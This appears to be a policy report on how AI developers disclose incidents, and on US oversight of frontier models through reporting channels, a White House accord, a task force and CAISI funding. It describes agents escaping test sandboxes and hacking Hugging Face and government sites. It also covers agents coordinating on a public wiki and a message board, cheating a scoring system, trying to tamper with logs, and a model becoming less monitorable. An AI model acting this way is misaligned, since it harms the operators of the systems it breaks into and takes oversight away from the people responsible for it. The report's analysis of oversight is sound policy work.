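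The wiki case is less flattering to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents made about 17,000 posts on a German site for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the posts and published them on 4 September. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

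Part of the trouble was that nobody had a clear category for agents coordinating through a public wiki. OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that the wiki doesn't fit neatly into either category. Such coordination is still a warning of the same failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a useful reporting system would have to accept reports of warning signs as well as of damage.

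### The other developers and their shared tester

Other companies had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Pardesi and Dey reported a similar intrusion by a Meta model. Metz and colleagues include Google DeepMind among the developers whose models have hacked others, though much less public detail is available about the Google cases. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened.

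At least some of the failures had a common source. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, misconfigured a test, which gave an OpenAI model internet access. The model broke into a real website through a basic weakness. OpenAI says that incidents involving other developers came from the same testing environment, that Irregular paused the tests, and that the affected parties were notified.

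This is the strongest case for sharing failure reports. The fault lay in a third company's equipment, so neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's engineers could have found it by studying the other company's models. The first developer to notice it could have told the others that day to check their own tests with Irregular. It is unclear which developer noticed first, or whether anyone warned the others before Irregular did.

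### Which US agencies OpenAI told

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the agents took only public information from the SEC, used no SEC credentials and changed nothing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that an agent used login details it had found online to get the census data, which were also public.

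The Education Department case looks more serious because an agent tried to hack the website of its civil rights office. The attempt was crude and failed. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found it independently, and OpenAI was still investigating when the news came out. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and sites in five states. Transluce could not clearly trace all of this activity to OpenAI.

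OpenAI said it had notified the agencies in recent weeks. It did not cite a law requiring it to, and developers do not appear to have a general federal duty to report that their models have misbehaved. American law puts most reporting duties on the victim. Federal agencies, for example, must report significant intrusions into their own systems to CISA. But an agency can report only what it has noticed, and the Education Department's reviews found no trace of an effect on its website or databases.

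The agencies mostly checked for damage. The SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no access to private information. The Commerce Department said the census information was public. These responses were sensible for website owners but did not address the model itself. It is unclear whether anyone passed the reports to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, like the Census Bureau, and has an agreement to test OpenAI's models.

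Most of the activity was probably harmless. OpenAI says that the agents were largely doing routine research and often use government sites because those sites are authoritative. The government would learn very little from receiving a report about every odd visit to a public web page. Picking out the attempted hack is harder, and in this case an outside lab did it first.

### What OpenAI changed, and who checked

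OpenAI quarantined the unreleased model that had led the attack and delayed some training. It also promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning. No federal agency appears to have contributed to these changes. OpenAI did work with the security firm CrowdStrike and with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which study whether AI models behave as intended.

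*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and within four hours they worked out how to cheat on any task in the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), a shorter summary with the same title, the agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

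OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. That excluded the wiki and the warnings in May and June. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. So the report is good evidence about the attack but weak evidence about how often OpenAI's agents did similar things.

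METR has since called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access they would need:

- the models themselves, so that investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete records of the incidents
- interviews with staff
- a way to search the training data for similar behaviour.

CAISI already gets some of this access under its testing agreements and could ask for the rest. But it cannot require developers to provide it, and OpenAI's choice of dates for METR and Redwood suggests what a developer may do when it sets the terms.

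### The Senate and FTC inquiries

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without permission (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked why the company had not disclosed the use of other sites, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood any information. Citing Time magazine, he quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He wanted answers by 24 September, and it is unclear whether he got them.

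Blumenthal also warned that later investigations could be harder. Investigators reconstructed the July attack largely from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI has said that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is "less monitorable", and Blumenthal cites researchers who fear that technical changes in Astra would hide the same kind of evidence in future incidents. If they are right, developers will understand fewer incidents, and a duty to report them will be less useful.

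Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in the same week. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that this included OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the FTC polices deceptive claims, a developer that advertised its test environments as secure while knowing that agents were escaping from them could face FTC action, whether or not the escape itself was illegal. It is unclear whether the FTC is investigating such claims.

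Such inquiries may discourage disclosure, because a company that admits a failure gives investigators their first evidence, when it might never have been investigated if it had kept quiet. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that sharing loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits, though its members would benefit from fewer of both.

The record from September suggests the opposite, at least for OpenAI. The company told Australia about the Medicare intrusion a day after Blumenthal's letter, published a reporting framework a week after the letter, and said on 25 September that it had notified "dozens" of organisations. Scrutiny may have sped up these steps, but newspapers and outside researchers were exposing incidents at the same time, so it is hard to credit the senators in particular. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the slow pace on the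 number of records to search, which is plausible for a review that will take months.

This record can't show whether any developer has hidden an incident that no outsider has found. Regulators could reduce the temptation to hide incidents by punishing concealment and false statements much more heavily than the failure itself. A company would then risk a lot and gain little by staying silent. Neither the FTC nor the Senate has offered developers these terms.

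### The channels that exist

Reporting failures publicly, reporting them to a government and sharing them with competitors are separate activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against mixing them up. Sharing is continuous and voluntary, and suits early warnings. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. In December 2026 the United States had parts of each.

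| Channel | What it is for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, shared among six companies | In use since 2025 |
| Treasury clearinghouse | Software vulnerabilities | Due by 2 July; unclear whether it is working |
| AI-ISAC | Threats to AI security, shared with operators of infrastructure | Proposed in July 2025; unclear whether it has opened |
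| California law | "Critical safety incidents" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York law | Serious safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's own framework | Public reports of its models' misbehaviour | In use since September 2026 |

The forum's agreement is the most developed. Its six members, which do not include Elon Musk's xAI, signed it in March 2025, and it limits them to using what they learn for safety and security. The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it names none. The agreement covers models' ability to act on their own, so it would have allowed OpenAI to warn the others about the message board in May, though it is unclear whether OpenAI did. The government would not have heard either way, because in May 2026 the forum was still only exploring how to share with officials.

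OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and the clearinghouse exists to get such flaws repaired. Its stated task does not include handling reports that a model has broken its limits. OpenAI reported flaws directly to the maker of the software that its agents had exploited to get online, which may well be faster when only one product is affected. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, so a wider role would need a source of funding.

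The AI Action Plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and power companies already have such centres, through which members warn each other of attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one, with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director. It was designed for threats to AI and infrastructure, and someone would have to decide whether a developer's own runaway agent counts as one.

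Anthropic's June promise to tell the government about significant jailbreaks has the same gap, because an agent that leaves its developer's sandbox without any prompting has not been jailbroken.

### State law and OpenAI's own deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to imposing a real duty to report failures. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the act defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

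The July attack does not clearly fit any of these categories. It injured nobody. It happened during a test, but the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, and it is debatable whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on external reporting that covers critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, and the public might not know if it had, since the law exempts such reports from the state's public-records act. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

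On 16 September, OpenAI also set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

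*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that complex cases have no fixed deadline and that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them. The framework's deadlines are therefore firmest for the least important incidents. The reason is that a full explanation takes time. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July and published its technical findings 36 days later, and a rule requiring everything within 12 days would have produced a worse report.

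The obvious solution is to ask developers for two reports. The first, due within about three days of discovery, would say which systems an agent had reached, whether it had stopped and whom the developer had told. The second would explain the cause once the developer knew it. OpenAI did something similar in July. It says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, and a short first notice would be an easy place to start.

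### Legal obstacles

Antitrust law is probably the smallest obstacle to sharing failure reports. It restricts agreements among competitors, so lawyers worry whenever competitors exchange private information. The usual danger is sharing prices and production plans, though, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The Frontier Model Forum designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law. Warning competitors about a sandbox that fails to contain a model should be safe, but agreeing that everyone will delay their next model until they fix the flaw is much riskier, even if the reason is good.

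Liability is a bigger worry. Section 4 of the June order, published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, and specifically mentions AI agents. Blumenthal wrote that the July operation could be considered a federal crime. A prosecution of OpenAI still looks unlikely, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

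A company that knows what its agents have been doing and carries on will find it harder to deny intent. If a developer formally reports an escape in May, it creates a dated record of what it knew, which a victim's lawyers could use against it in July. This legal risk most affects reports of near misses, which other developers could learn from before anyone is harmed.

Once a report reaches a federal agency, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential business information, which since a 2019 Supreme Court decision has included information that a company customarily keeps private, at least where the government promised to protect it. Most technical reports to CAISI would probably qualify, but a company can't be certain in advance. The exemption also does not stop Congress from demanding the report.

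The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written to address all of these fears. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of a cyberattack in the approved way, gives them an antitrust exemption for doing so, and shields the information they share from public-records requests. Its first weakness is that Congress gave it an expiry date. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. It is unclear whether it was in force in December 2026.

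The act is also poorly suited to reporting failures by AI agents. It covers technical information, such as a software flaw or a method of getting past a security control, so OpenAI could have used it to share the flaws that its agents exploited. Other developers would most need to know that training had rewarded the agents for cheating, or that the agents kept attacking when a task was impossible, but those findings are harder to fit into the act's definition. The act protects only the sharing of information, so Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in. Renewing the act would be worthwhile, but Congress would have to widen it to cover failures of the model.

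### What aviation does differently

Aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

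The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many hesitated, since the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against the people who filed them, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

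No agency plays NASA's role for AI. CAISI seems the natural recipient of failure reports, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which switched off Fable 5 in June through another of its offices. The head of that office told Congress that analysing the risk was CAISI's responsibility. A developer's lawyer would notice that a report sent to CAISI might reach that office. Congress could forbid such sharing, or put the reporting system in an agency that has no power over developers.

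Reports are also much harder to anonymize than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name and a flight number usually hides who made a mistake. But it has only about six frontier developers, and anyone in the industry could tell which one had filed a report that 1,200 agents had built a message board inside a software store. Promises about how the government may use a report would therefore have to provide most of the protection that anonymity provides in aviation.

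Aviation's confidential reporting system also doesn't handle crashes. Airlines must report those immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence and doesn't let the airline choose which week to examine. Pilots can report near misses in confidence partly because a separate system handles the serious cases. If AI had only a confidential system, developers could use it to hide a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

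Aviation's practice of having individual people file the reports would be easier to copy. The team at OpenAI that saw the message board in May knew more than the managers who handled the outage in July. With a confidential channel for employees, the team could have shared that knowledge outside the company six weeks before the attack. A person who files a report would be harder to identify among thousands of employees than a company would be among six, but colleagues might still guess who it was, so the channel would need strong protection against retaliation.

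## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had admitted that their models had accessed systems that were off limits to them. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. In it, the companies promise to control their own models and let outsiders check the controls. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Neither the accord nor the force has yet led to a publicly known repair to a model.

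### What the companies promised

The accord is two pages long, and one page contains only signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Besides Trump, the signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta signed after staying out of CAISI's tests for nearly two years.

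The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
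2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Their stated aim is technology that "behaves as intended". This is close to reliability in the broad sense and covers much more than the hacking threshold in Trump's June order. A company could also use the four layers to reduce ordinary mistakes, though the accord names only severe dangers.

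None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. But according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates. CNA reports most of them, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement.

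| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review its compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

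These dates make the accord much easier to check, but an auditor could start work a month before the company has any standards to audit against. That may do no harm if the auditor helps to write the standards, although it would then be judging its own work. More seriously, the companies have no common deadline for introducing the technical controls. They only have to announce their own dates by the end of December.

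It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one set for all six companies or a different set for each. A common minimum would let outsiders compare the companies, but a company that wrote its own could choose a level it already met.

### What the audit leaves open

The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer that plans to monitor 10% of its agents' test runs, and does so, could pass the audit while leaving the other 90% unmonitored. A useful audit would also cover whether 10% is enough.

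Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also lacks many other details, most of which American law already settles for the annual audit of large listed companies' financial controls.

| Question | Audit of financial controls | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Published standards from a public oversight board | Not specified |
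| What makes the auditor independent? | The law bars the auditor from selling many other services to the same client | The accord requires independence but does not define it |
| What can the auditor see? | An auditor denied essential records must withhold its opinion or withdraw | Not specified |
| Who sees the findings? | Investors see the auditor's opinion | The board committee; no one else is specified |
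| What follows a failure? | The company must disclose a serious weakness, and regulators can act | The committee ensures a repair, with no deadline or penalty |

Auditors' independence matters because few organisations know how to test frontier models, and some of them already work for the developers. Irregular, the company whose misconfigured test gave an OpenAI model internet access, would be a poor choice to audit the safety of that test. An auditor that hopes to sell a developer other work also has a reason to judge that developer leniently.

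Access affects what even an honest auditor can find. Suppose a company's monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a month and its staff ignore 50 of them. An auditor who reads 30 alerts chosen at random has about a 21% chance of missing all 50, but with 100 alerts the chance falls below 1%. Reading alerts also can't reveal behaviour that never caused one. To test for such gaps, the auditor would need permission to stage some misbehaviour, such as having a test agent try to reach the internet, and check whether the monitoring raised an alert.

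The board committee could be the most useful layer. If OpenAI's directors had received regular reports before the Hugging Face attack, they might have asked what staff were doing about the early warnings. But they would have needed to be independent enough to insist on an answer. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

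The accord does not provide for sending findings to the government, other developers or the public. If an auditor found a fault that also affected a competitor's model, the accord would not require anyone to warn the competitor, although the companies could raise it at their regular meetings.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

The force is a temporary task force, not a new agency. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC.

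Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, also lists Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles as members. Outside participants include David Sacks, who led opposition to an early draft of the June order, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The White House can extend the force's work or move its functions to an agency. At its first meeting the force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, covering:

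- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability", which comes closest to reliability.

Sacks co-chairs that council, so he will help produce advice for a task force in which he also takes part.

The force's budget and staff are unclear, and it appears to have no legal powers of its own. Under its charter, it must review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways for the government to respond better under its existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of AI risks. Still, several members run agencies with considerable power. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Bessent's department leads the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order in the Federal Register created.

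The force's relation to the federal testers is also unclear. The NSA is linked to it through the Pentagon's members and through Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. CAISI's link is less certain, because press accounts of the membership don't mention the commerce secretary, though they don't list everyone. The force could ask CAISI to review the companies' audits, or it could leave CAISI's role uncertain.

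### A reporting system under Emil Michael

A federal system for reporting models' failures could be the force's most useful product. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build it. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a separate working group on the accord.

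The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the warning came before anyone had publicly defined which incidents companies should report or how soon.

Michael is a difficult choice for this job. He represented the Pentagon in its contract dispute with Anthropic, and the company might well hesitate to send him a list of Claude's newest faults. But he knows the Pentagon's needs and has the authority to get agencies' attention. A written rule that officials may not use the reports in contract disputes would help more than replacing him, since his successor would also be tempted to use them that way.

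### Andrew Ferguson's two jobs

Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the FTC's investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers came one day after the accord. Four days after the news, Trump named the FTC's chairman, Ferguson, as one of the force's leaders. Ferguson now helps run a policy that relies on these companies' cooperation while his agency investigates them for possible violations.

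A company might not report a failure to the force because it expects Ferguson's investigators to learn of it. Ferguson might go easy on a signatory because a public case against it would make the accord look like a failure. Officials could also use the investigation to pressure companies on matters unrelated to consumers.

There is a respectable case for including Ferguson. He said in August that the FTC's AI enforcement focuses on companies whose products don't live up to their marketing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). This approach could give the accord some of the force it lacks. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A vaguer promise, such as having "robust" controls, would be much harder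 to enforce.

Ferguson also enforces antitrust law, which could apply to the signatories because they are competitors who have agreed to set standards together. In September Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson replied, without naming Anthropic, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that the leading developers needed no exemption for safety talks. As a member of the force, Ferguson could tell the companies in advance which kinds of standards they can discuss without antitrust risk, though his comments suggest he would not be especially lenient.

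It is unclear whether Ferguson has stepped back from decisions about the signatories or whether any rule limits what the force shares with the FTC. The simplest protection would be to let other FTC officials direct the investigation and require them to request any company records formally, as they would have to if Ferguson were not on the force.

### One coordinator and many agencies

The best argument for the force is that responsibility for frontier models is badly scattered among agencies, as Anthropic found with Claude Fable 5. A body that answers directly to the president could settle disagreements between those agencies. It could also give developers one place to report a failure and pass the report to every agency that needed it.

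For this to work, the force's decisions have to bind the agencies. If Anthropic still had to notify CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department separately, the force would only add a fifth office to notify. A temporary body is also poorly suited to a job that requires staff to understand several companies' systems over many years. The charter allows for a transfer to a permanent agency, which would solve this second problem.

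Putting an intelligence chief in charge has disadvantages too. Clayton has access to classified threat information that most civilian officials lack, but his early statements focused on competition with foreign adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal. A coordinator who thinks this way may be reluctant to recommend a delay, even when a model needs more work.

### Can the companies police themselves?

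Speed is the accord's main advantage over legislation. If the companies keep to their dates, each will have an outside auditor 93 days after signing. Congress did not receive the American AI Security Act until November. Vance has said that he prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Bessent argues that the people in the laboratories must accept responsibility (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). He has a point, since repairs depend on them. But responsibility usually includes consequences for failure, and the accord contains none. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Two weeks earlier, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group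 of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those companies, but his objection still applies to standards that six of them write in private.

The commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 offer some evidence of how well such promises work. Sixteen companies eventually joined, including every company in the new accord except xAI. They promised internal and external security testing, progress on sharing information, and technology for detecting AI-generated content.

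About a year later, MIT Technology Review found that companies had made progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, protection against insider threats, research into social risks, and watermarks for AI-generated material, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. They had more to do on publicly reporting what their systems could do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. They had apparently done better at improving their own defences than at allowing outside scrutiny. If that pattern holds, the accord's internal controls should work better than its audits.

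It is hard to know how much of the progress came from the commitments. Companies had commercial reasons to improve security, and OpenAI had used outside red-teamers on GPT-4 before July 2023. The commitments may still have helped safety staff win arguments inside their companies, but nobody outside can measure that.

The promises also looked fragile when the presidency changed hands. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they abandoned the promises, and Anthropic went on giving government testers access to its models. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted at the time that safety and compliance would become lower priorities under Trump. The prediction looked right when Trump repealed Biden's order, but less so now that his administration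 has asked for audits.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates and making a board committee responsible. Its main weakness is that a company could do much less than it promised without customers or competitors noticing. Thorough auditing costs money and may delay a release, so a company that suspects its rivals of skimping on audits has a reason to do the same. Publishing each auditor's name, the standard it used, the access it had and a summary of unfixed faults would reduce this temptation. Companies could leave out details that would help an attacker.

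The force will probably have to judge the accord before it has much evidence. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have had one for only 43 days when the force's report is due. That is enough time to check whether a monitoring team exists, but probably not whether the team catches misbehaving agents. If the force wants to know whether self-policing works, it should extend its review until the first audits are finished and ask to see the results.

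## Proposals to give CAISI money, staff and legal standing

The Super Intelligence Force may recommend more work for CAISI in February 2027, but CAISI would struggle to do it. In early December 2026 the centre had about $10 million a year, no permanent director and no law guaranteeing its existence. Two think tanks have proposed a much larger centre and estimated its cost, and members of Congress have written bills that would support CAISI or make testing compulsory. None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber.

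### CAISI's condition in December 2026

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to a plan that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published in May. Congress provided $10 million. The rest was half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI has probably had less to spend since October than it had a year earlier.

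Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's instructions to NIST, which required it to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million.

President Trump asked Congress to increase CAISI's funding for 2027. *NIST Budget Update*, by the NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the request at $28 million, up from $11 million, while the Institute for Progress puts it at $27 million. The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut them slightly further. Other parts of NIST could become reluctant to lend CAISI staff if it grows while the rest of the agency shrinks.

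By early December Congress had not approved the increase. The government was running on a stopgap spending law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), and the Senate committee's chair had not said when it would debate its own spending bills. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White House was already seeking exemptions in the next stopgap. Stopgaps usually hold agencies to the previous year's funding level, so another one would probably leave CAISI at about $10 million.

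The annual defence authorisation act often carries unrelated measures, but it doesn't look like a promising route for CAISI this year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI measures lawmakers were trying to attach in November concerned chip exports to China.

Any of these bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, take control that day with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier-model safety but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

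CAISI's leadership has been even less stable than its funding. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

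Recruiting is difficult because AI companies can offer an experienced researcher several times the top of the standard federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. NIST can exceed that limit for some senior scientists, but a candidate would also have to accept that CAISI's last two directors left within months.

CAISI also has no statute. The Commerce Department created it and has renamed it twice, and could presumably close it without asking Congress.

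### The $84 million plan

The Institute for Progress listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given CAISI, and estimated how many people each would need. It talked to leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar institutions. It put the annual cost at $26 million for a limited centre and up to $84 million for one that could do everything on the list.

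| Work of the full centre | Cost per year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts and their ideas into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Running tests and tracking AI progress | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32 million | |

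The staff numbers come from dividing each cost by about $351,000, the amount the plan budgets per employee. That amount is the $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. The plan then adds 10% for overhead, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing.

The plan's cost therefore depends almost entirely on pay. If CAISI had to pay 50% more to hire good people, the full centre would cost about $126 million. Computing would cost about $6 million a year, and tripling that would raise the total to only about $95 million.

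The plan also assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. This looks optimistic, because difficult tests have often become too easy for frontier models within a year or two. If CAISI had to keep rebuilding its tests, it could not reassign those engineers.

The limited centre would run basic tests on new American and foreign models, covering hacking, weapons and hidden backdoors. It could meet with industry twice a year and send a small team to international standards bodies. But it couldn't write AI incidents into industry standards and could do little to help set up the proposed AI-ISAC, the channel for sharing information about threats with infrastructure operators. Trump's 2027 budget request would pay for roughly this version. NIST prepared the request before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, and the Institute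 for Progress argues that it is now too small.

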